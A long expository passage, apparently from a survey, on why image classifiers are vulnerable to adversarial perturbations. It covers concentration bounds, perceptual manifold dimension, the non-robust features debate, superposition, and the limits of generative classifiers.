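People make mistakes on photographs, so a similar limit for photographs might apply to them, but the digits suggest it would be a loose one. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate on MNIST had an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error, while the imaginary classifier with a 1% error rate reached 6.59. A classifier could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate, and people may be more robust than networks of similar accuracy.

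Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result about pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible pictures. A random picture of that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial image within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

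Here U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over all possible pictures. The formula covers every classifier, including a person, so the size of U matters a great deal. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the guarantee is 93% if U is 1, and it vanishes once U passes 15. A class with a U that low would be almost as varied as pure static. If the pictures of a class used only half the range of each of their 3,072 values, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072. The guarantee would then begin only at a distance of about 18, or 85 grey levels per value, which is a visible change. For an L∞ budget of 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing even when U is 1.

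The theorem is therefore compatible with stable human vision, but only because it doesn't establish how robust a classifier of real photographs could be. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated in a small part of the input space. If people are as robust as they seem, that is evidence that photographs are concentrated in this way.

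Shafahi and colleagues also conclude that higher dimension does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. If each pixel of a digit is replaced with a block of identical pixels, the L2 distance needed to defeat every possible classifier grows in proportion to the picture's own L2 length, so the problem gets neither harder nor easier. They also found that classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, were far more vulnerable than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of pictures within each CIFAR-10 class.

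### A theorem about untrained networks

Unlike the results above, the one Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* depends on how a network computes its answer. It concerns convolutional networks with two possible answers and random weights, as they are before training. For a given input with values no larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant length reverses the answer with a probability of at least 95%. The length of a typical input grows with √d, where d is the number of values in the input, so the step's length is a fraction of order 1/√d of the input's length. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) had already proved that such perturbations exist, but at a greater distance from the input and without a way to find them.

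The proof establishes three bounds. With high probability, the network's output is no larger than some constant a, its gradient at the input is at least some constant C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. Moving the input that far along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output towards zero, therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3), or 4a/3, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. The third bound makes precise Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that the network is almost linear over the short distance that matters.

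The constants depend on the number of layers and on the bend that each layer applies. The proof needs a fixed number of layers, limits on how much their width may grow, and a smooth bend, which excludes the common rule of replacing negative results with zero. These restrictions may be only technical. The random weights are a more important limitation. "Most networks" in the title means most networks with randomly drawn weights, and such a network recognises nothing. Its answer for a panda is arbitrary, so reversing it is not really an error. The theorem does not carry over to people, whose brains are not randomly drawn, or to adversarially trained networks, which are demonstrably more robust. It does suggest that networks are fragile before training starts and that ordinary training fails to fix this.

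### The set of pictures a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is to blame, but they locate it in the network. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all pictures that the network confidently assigns to it:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in a picture. Fort, one of the three researchers, had studied such regions earlier in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022).

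Nobody can list all the pictures in the set, so the researchers sampled it. Each sample starts with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. A program then changes the picture along the gradient that raises log p(c | x), resets any value that leaves the permitted range, and stops as soon as p(c | x) passes 0.9. The researchers collected up to a million samples per class.

To measure the dimension of the samples, they used the participation ratio:

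d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The λ_j are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variations along different directions are uncorrelated. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. A direction with relatively little variance adds little to d. For example, with a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 3,071 others, d is only 1.7.

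The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for the photographs in a class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers call the mismatch exponential, meaning that the network confidently labels as "cat" exponentially many pictures that no person would call a cat.

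A set with so many dimensions should also be close to everything else. To make this precise, they modelled the set as a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the space of pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random pictures differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each value. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, that difference remains in full, which gives the first term. The second term is the distance by which the picture overshoots the ellipsoid in the other directions.

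With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance is about 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid, almost the same as between two random pictures. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, it falls to about 50 in the researchers' simulation. (The formula gives only 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) A squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, while changing every value by 8/255 moves an image a distance of only 1.7. The model correctly predicts that the distance falls as the ellipsoid's dimension rises, but it does not explain why adversarial images are as close as they are.

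If the idea is right, more robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and the distance from random static to the manifold increased. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class. The most robust networks had about 250 on average, far more than the photographs have. Most of the samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks did not. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with only 140, 133 and 80 dimensions. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

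The researchers also examined CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to score how well an image matches a text. They searched for images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom". As a control, they used a meaningless string of letters beginning "kjdbfkw". The set of images that reached this score had the same dimension for the gibberish as for the real descriptions.

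| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
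| CLIP, real and gibberish prompts | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

The gibberish result shows that CLIP can have a large, high-dimensional set of confident matches for text that names no concept. Because the measured figure is the same for "bedroom" and for random letters, it may not reflect anything about bedrooms. Part of the problem is that few if any photographs of bedrooms meet the threshold for CLIP's "bedroom" set, since real photographs usually reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple description.

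### What the dimensions measure

The figure of about 10 comes from photographs, used as a proxy for all the images that people would accept as a cat. But people also recognise a cat in a photograph with a little noise added in any direction. Strictly speaking, the set of images they accept therefore also extends in all 3,072 directions.

The participation ratio gives little weight to directions with little variance, which removes much of this objection. If the pixel values in a class have a standard deviation of a quarter of the range, adding random noise of 8/255 to each value raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.3. For ImageNet photographs, noise of about 20 grey levels, which people tolerated in the experiment on wormholes, raises it from 20 to 24. For CIFAR-10, noise as strong as the pictures themselves would raise it from 10 to about 40. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026),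 an analysis of transformer networks, equal noise in all directions raises the ratio towards the total number of dimensions, but here the effect is far too weak to close a gap between 10 and 3,060.

With this weighting, however, shrinking a set to a thousandth of its size leaves its participation ratio unchanged, so the ratio cannot be used to show that a set fills the space. Similarly, when the radii in the ellipsoid formula are close to zero, the distance stays at D/6 for every d. The claim that a network's "cat" region is large therefore has to be based on the measured distances.

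A more serious problem is that the two sets of samples come from different procedures. An ordinary network confidently labels most photographs of cats correctly, so those photographs also belong to its manifold. Measured on them alone, the network would also score about 10. The figure of 3,060 comes from a search that starts with static, and pure static has nearly the same dimension. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is biased when samples are few. For pure noise, N samples in D dimensions give a ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, that is 3,063 for pictures of CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 for those of ImageNet size, very close to the results for the ordinary networks.

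The likely reason is that a small change to static is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, so the finished sample is still mostly the static it started from. In that case, the high dimension is just another description of the fragility it is meant to explain. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs of other classes, the distances to the manifold were strongly correlated with those from static and slightly shorter. This supports the claim that the manifold is also close to photographs. But they compared only distances, and samples that started from photographs might well have had a much lower dimension.

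This problem is smaller for the robust networks, since the search has to change the static much more before they become confident. Their samples also differ visibly from static, so the fall from 3,060 to 250 reflects a real difference in what they accept. The size of the fall is less certain, because some of the trend may come from differences in confidence alone. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even about the photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%, so a threshold of 90% excludes many real cats from the robust networks' manifolds.

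The trend is also only a correlation. Adversarial training could both make networks robust and shrink their manifolds, without the smaller manifolds causing the robustness. The researchers did not train a network specifically to have a low-dimensional manifold and then attack it. A network that had learned to give low confidence to static, for example, might have a much smaller manifold by this measure and still mistake a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon.

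## Patterns that predict labels but that people do not use

Separately trained networks are often sensitive to changes in the same directions. High dimension gives an attacker many directions to choose from, but it does not explain this overlap. One possible reason is that the networks learn from similar pictures under the same training rule. The cross-entropy loss falls whenever a network assigns more probability to the correct label, whatever the basis. A faint regularity in the pixel values of cat photographs can therefore lower the loss as much as a cat's ears can, if both predict the label equally well.

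Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image collections contain many patterns that predict labels but that people do not use. Networks learn to use these patterns, they argue, and adversarial perturbations work by changing them to indicate a different label. If so, a network that labels an altered picture of a panda "gibbon" may be detecting a pattern that does help identify gibbons.

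### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions are for two classes, with y = +1 for one and y = −1 for the other. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all pictures and their labels. A feature is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

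E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label in real pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse the prediction.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). Ear shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint pixel pattern averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class. After scaling, ear shape has a usefulness of 0.71 and the pattern 0.89, so the pattern is the better predictor. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.25, usefulness falls to 0.53 for ear shape and −1.34 for the pattern.

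In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, each feature counts in proportion to its usefulness, regardless of its robustness. If the measurements in the example are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier adds the ear measurement to 40 times the pattern measurement. It is right 98.7% of the time without an attack and less than 1% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the ear measurement is right 84% of the time without an attack and 77% under attack. Training on labels leads to the first classifier, which is the correct result by the standard of the loss because that classifier is more accurate on unaltered pictures.

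Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this kind mathematically. Adversarial training makes the classifier treat the faint pattern as noisier than it is, which reduces the pattern's weight. This makes the classifier more robust but lowers its accuracy, as happens in real networks. The trade-off is not inevitable. They also give an example where one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces a fragile one that is just as accurate.

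For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula for how much usefulness is left under attack:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ

Here a is the list of weights, ‖a‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is the typical size of the sum over real pictures. So a feature is fragile if it varies little among real pictures compared with how much an attacker can change it. The thin directions along which Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt have the same property. When Goh examined the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, none of the main patterns of variation was clearly both useful and fragile. But adding up many fragile patterns, each of little use alone, produced a feature that was both.

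Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, although the part that predicts the label is robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such mixtures, but say that their experiments support a stronger claim than the definition allows them to state.

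### Training on rebuilt pictures

If non-robust features in the training pictures cause the vulnerability, removing them should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to filter them out. For each training picture, they recorded the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. They then took another training picture at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps so that it produced nearly the same numbers. They gave the result the first picture's label.

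A rebuilt picture keeps what the robust network responds to in the original. Any other pattern comes from the random starting picture, so it should have no connection with the label. As a control, the researchers built a second set in the same way with an ordinary network as the filter. They trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on unaltered and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, with L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5:

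| Training pictures | Training method | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The two rebuilt sets led to similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, but only the first gave appreciable robustness. The same happened when the new network had a different design from the filter. In their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that no standard ingredient of training is enough to cause adversarial images on every dataset, since the same ingredients produced a fairly robust network here.

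But the filter removed only part of the problem. At the usual budget of 0.5, the new network's robust accuracy was less than a third of the filter network's. Some of the loss arises because rebuilt pictures differ from real ones. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 62% on unseen rebuilt pictures and 48% on real ones. Its robustness also depended on adversarial training, which had made the filter network robust. The experiment shows that training on a set of pictures can pass robustness from one network to another, but it does not show how to find such pictures without a robust network.

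### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment instead tries to leave only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues chose a class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, then altered the picture by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 to make an ordinary network assign it to that class. They labelled the altered picture with the chosen class. Nearly all of these labels are plainly wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

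In one version, the new class was random, so the visible object was unrelated to the label. The new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other version, each class was relabelled as the next one on the list, so all birds had the label "cat" and all cats the label "deer". The accuracy was 43.7%. With nine groups of ImageNet classes, the accuracies for the two versions were 87.9% and 64.4%.

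The second version gave the more surprising result. A person who learned from its training set would think that "deer" is the word for cats, and would call an unaltered cat a deer. The network could have done the same, because the visible objects predict the labels in the training set perfectly. But across all ten classes, its answers matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. The training images labelled "cat" were all birds with a perturbation towards "cat". To recognise cats, the network must have learned something from those perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

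This would not happen if the perturbations exploited only accidents of the first network's weights, because the new network would then have learned a pattern that is useless on real pictures. Goh's mixtures would not produce this result either. Perturbing a mixture would change only its useless part. The useful part would still match the visible object, so a network that learned it would give the shifted labels. That is nearly what happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5%.

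The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims and published their comments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the effect with their own code.

The version with random labels has a weakness. A perturbation can also add a trace of something visible, and a network can learn from that trace because nothing else visible predicts the label. In Nakkiran's example, a dog perturbed towards "aeroplane" turns slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To measure this effect, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple linear classifier on robust features only. It reached 23.5% in the version with random labels, so visible traces account for some of the 63.3%. In the version with shifted labels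 it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so that version's 43.7% is the safer evidence.

Another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), showed that a network trained on unaltered pictures with entirely wrong labels can also do well on the original test, if the labels are another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues answer that this is the same process as learning from perturbed pictures. If a model calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, a new network can learn from that error that green goes with frogs, which is often true. Wallace's result makes learning from wrong labels less strange, but it doesn't weaken the inference about perturbations, which requires only that the patterns a network learns from them also predict the correct labels of real pictures.

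*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of how useful these patterns are in general. If non-robust features were as useful as the ordinary features of images, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. A high score on one labelling task does not show that it can.

### Adversarial images with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial images that contain no useful feature. An ordinary attack on a network f lowers the loss for the wrong label t. Nakkiran added a second term, computed with ten other networks f_i of the same design, trained from different random starting weights:

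L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

The attack lowers this sum, which favours pictures that f assigns to the wrong class t while the other ten still give the correct label y. Patterns that networks generally treat as signs of t would raise the second term, so the attack is steered away from them. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded against f 98.6% of the time, about as often as the ordinary attack. But only 0.8% of attempts made a newly trained network give the same wrong label, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. With an L2 budget of 2.5, these rates were 1.7% and 82.5%.

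Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. Each row is for a new network trained on altered pictures with shifted labels. The researchers compared its answers on unaltered pictures with both the correct labels and the shifted ones.

| Source of the perturbations | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network, L2 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
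| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network, L2 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, attack that avoids transfer, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, attack that avoids transfer, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on images from the new attack learned what a person would learn from them and called cats deer. The attack's perturbations misled the original network almost every time, but the newly trained one learned nothing about real pictures from them. Nakkiran calls these perturbations bugs, meaning faults of one classifier that do not reflect anything in the data.

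When he used ordinary attacks with the L∞ budget, the new network's predictions matched the visible objects more often than the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found with their L2 budget. The network still learned something from the perturbations, since 23.7% is well above the 2.5% from the new attack, but networks don't always rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones.

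Nakkiran's other example has no non-robust features in the data. Every picture is all black or all white with a little noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this problem and withstand changes of up to 45% of the range from black to white. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such pictures until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.5% of the range then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. To fit a wrong label, the network has to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical pictures. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the errors.

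Engstrom and colleagues accept both demonstrations. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial image comes from a useful feature, and Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes in a footnote, with Nakkiran's images as an example. They claim that repairing faults such as overfitting will not be enough, because a fault-free network would still learn fragile patterns that predict the label. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing also failed to mislead other networks.

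### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. Here a feature is a property, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in the space of one layer's outputs. A layer with n outputs has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition is common. For example, ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network, computes 1,000 class scores from a layer with 512 outputs.

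Suppose a layer has two outputs and stores evidence for three classes along these directions:

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), truck = (−0.6, 0.8)

If a picture contains amounts a_i of the three features, the layer's output is the sum of the directions v_i, each multiplied by its amount. The network reads feature j by projecting this output onto v_j, which gives

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The second term is interference from the other features. It does little harm when only one feature is present, since that feature then has the highest reading. A picture with amounts of 1 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0 for truck gives readings of 1, 0.7 and −0.04, so the answer is "cat". If an attacker adds 0.25 of truck, the readings become 0.85, 0.90 and 0.21, and the answer changes to "dog", even though the amount of dog is the same and the amount of cat is still the largest. With a third output, each feature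 could have its own direction. The readings would then be 1, 0.7 and 0.25, and the answer would still be "cat".

The most efficient attack changes each feature in proportion to v_i · (v_dog − v_cat). In this example the proportions are −1 for cat, +1 for dog and +1.4 for truck, so the attack changes the truck feature most, even though it is unrelated to either class. A perturbation built from many unrelated features would look like noise, as adversarial perturbations against ordinary networks do.

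Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea by varying the amount of superposition. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. They varied how often each feature was present across the networks, from always to one time in ten. Rare features seldom occur together, so they can share directions with little interference, and superposition increased as the features became rarer. The networks also became more vulnerable, meaning that a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input caused more reconstruction error. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

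Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which could affect robustness directly. Gorton and Lewis expect that effect to work against their finding, because fewer active features should give an attacker less to exploit. They also tested the other direction and found that adversarial training, with feature rarity unchanged, reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from real networks, because nobody knows the full list of features in an ImageNet network or can control how much superposition it has. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to describe a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a long list. Autoencoders of the same size reconstructed the layer outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign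 of less superposition. But a network that had stopped using non-robust features would also have fewer features to store, so Ilyas and colleagues' account fits this result equally well.

### Where superposition predicts the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task whose correct answer they could recompute after any perturbation. Each input contained some evidence for every class, and the correct class was the one with the most. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had only a third as many, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the interference formula predicts. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92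 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

The researchers then inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers, a type of network based on self-attention. They used only the class directions to predict how an attack that makes the network label a truck as a car, for example, would affect the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. A network with only two dimensions for ten classes is unusual, though, and its accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for ten dimensions. Without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights made the network use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6.

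So the predictions are good when the network has too few dimensions to represent its features separately, and poor otherwise. They also concern an attack's side effects on other classes, not how easily the network is fooled. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no robustness, although its ten classes need at most ten directions. Either its weakness has another cause, or the superposition is in earlier layers, for which Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim it is necessary.

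### What transfers between networks

If adversarial perturbations reverse useful patterns in the data, they should transfer between networks that have learned the same patterns. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with shifted labels, made with a ResNet-50, and measured how well each then classified unaltered pictures. The designs that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that, when trained normally, were most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since networks learned nothing from them and they hardly transferred. This would also explain why perturbations from ordinary networks have so little effect on people, if people do not rely on these patterns.

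On the superposition account, two networks also have to arrange their features similarly for attacks to transfer between them. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to occur together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. The vision transformers also developed similar patterns of interference from one training run to the next.

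Both accounts therefore trace transfer to regularities in the data, and the ring experiment does not clearly distinguish between them. If neighbouring classes often occur together, evidence for one also helps to predict the other, so the data may also contain useful, non-robust features. The accounts differ on what would happen if a network had more room to represent features but learned from the same pictures. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, using a fragile pattern would still help the network predict the label. Stevinson and colleagues expect the same feature to be robust if it has its own direction and fragile if it interferes with the class decision. Nobody has yet tested this on a full-sized classifier, because there is no known way to remove its superposition while keeping everything else the same.

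*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. The "bug" and "feature" explanations therefore conflict only if each has to cover every adversarial image. The same network can be vulnerable to both kinds, and the method of attack affects which kind an attacker finds. Superposition could produce either. Many networks would share interference that follows from regularities in the data, so images exploiting it would transfer between them, while interference that depends on the random starting weights would resemble one of Nakkiran's bugs. A defence has to deal with both kinds, since Nakkiran's attack succeeded almost every time even when it had to avoid whatever the other networks would recognise.

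## Whether modelling the pixels gives protection

Networks trained only on labels pick up fragile patterns because using any pattern that predicts the label reduces the loss. A model of the pictures has to account for every pixel, so it should be harder to mislead by changing a few such patterns. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, argue that a picture labelled "bus" should contain the parts of a bus, which can be checked using a model of how buses look. On this view, an altered picture of a panda would keep its label because it would still be far more probable as a picture of a panda than of a gibbon. If an attack did change the label, the picture might be so improbable under every class that a program could refuse to classify it.

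### From a model of pictures to a label

An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns p(y | x). A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of each possible picture given the label, and works backwards from there. The probability that a picture and a label occur together is p(x | y) p(y), but it is also p(y | x) p(x). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

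Here p(y) is the share of pictures that belong to class y, and p(x), the probability of the picture regardless of its class, is the sum of p(x | k) p(k) over all classes k. If all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class that makes the picture most probable.

These probabilities are so small that researchers work with their logarithms, in bits (base 2) or nats (base e). One nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose log p(x | y) is −6,388 nats for "panda" and −6,398 nats for "gibbon". Only the difference of 10 nats affects the label, and it makes "panda" e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable.

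Bayes' rule also limits the protection a generative classifier can give. On pictures that really occur, a perfect generative model and a perfect discriminative one give the same answers, since both arrive at the true p(y | x). The imaginary cats and dogs in the discussion of non-robust features differed in ear shape and in a faint pixel pattern. A generative classifier that has learned both measurements exactly gives the pattern 40 times the weight of the ears, just as the most accurate discriminative classifier does. If an attacker shifts both measurements of an average cat by 0.25 towards "dog", the model rates the altered cat as about 36,000 times as probable for a dog as for a cat. The altered cat is not unusual for a dog either, because about 13% of real dogs are at least as far from the average dog.

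On images that never occur naturally, a classifier that models the pixels can give different answers from one trained only to predict labels, because training on labels doesn't determine how to classify those images. If most adversarial images are of this kind, as Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries suggests, modelling the pixels could help. It would help less against perturbations made of patterns that real photographs also contain.

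### How little the label counts

For a picture with its label, the loss of a generative model splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The second part is the ordinary classification loss. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that it is a tiny share of the total. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the label has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A typical model of CIFAR-10 needs somewhat more than 3 bits per pixel value, or over 9,000 bits for a picture of 3,072 values. Going from random guessing to perfect knowledge of the labels therefore reduces the total by less than 0.04%, and modelling the texture of grass slightly better can easily reduce it by more.

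The experiments used versions of Glow, a network that converts a picture into random-looking numbers through reversible steps and can therefore compute the picture's likelihood exactly. Trained for likelihood alone, Glow classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and needed 3.47 bits per dimension to encode them. Adding a classification term to the loss raised the accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihood worse, at 3.54 bits per dimension. Over a whole picture that difference is roughly 200 bits, about 60 times the most information a label can carry.

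Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show how little a good likelihood can mean. Take an excellent model p and mix it with a model q that produces nothing but noise:

0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

This mixture generates noise 99% of the time. But its probability for any picture is at least a hundredth of p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, below that of the excellent model p. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension amounts to 21 nats over 3,072 values, so the mixture would score better than a sensible model that needed 0.01 bits per dimension more than p.

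The mixture can still classify well, however. For a real photograph, the weight that the excellent model has in the mixture's answer is

σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. A photograph is so much more probable under p than under noise that this weight is practically 1. Theis and colleagues conclude that a model needs testing on the task it is meant for. For robustness this means attacking it, since neither a high likelihood nor beautiful samples can stand in for that test.

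### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

The plan to reject improbable pictures depends on the model giving unfamiliar pictures a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers and pictures of a single flat colour. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood:

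| Pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| One flat colour | 0.589 |

Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than the pictures it was trained on. The gap between house numbers and new CIFAR-10 pictures was about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow left the gap almost unchanged. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood.

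Theis and colleagues explain that a model's negative log-likelihood, in bits, is the average length of the files it could compress the pictures into without loss. Plain, smooth pictures compress well whatever they show, and a flat colour compresses best.

Nalisnick and colleagues give a mathematical version. They approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the average picture. If house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures have the same average, the difference between their expected log-likelihoods is roughly

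½ Tr[ H (Σ_house − Σ_CIFAR) ]

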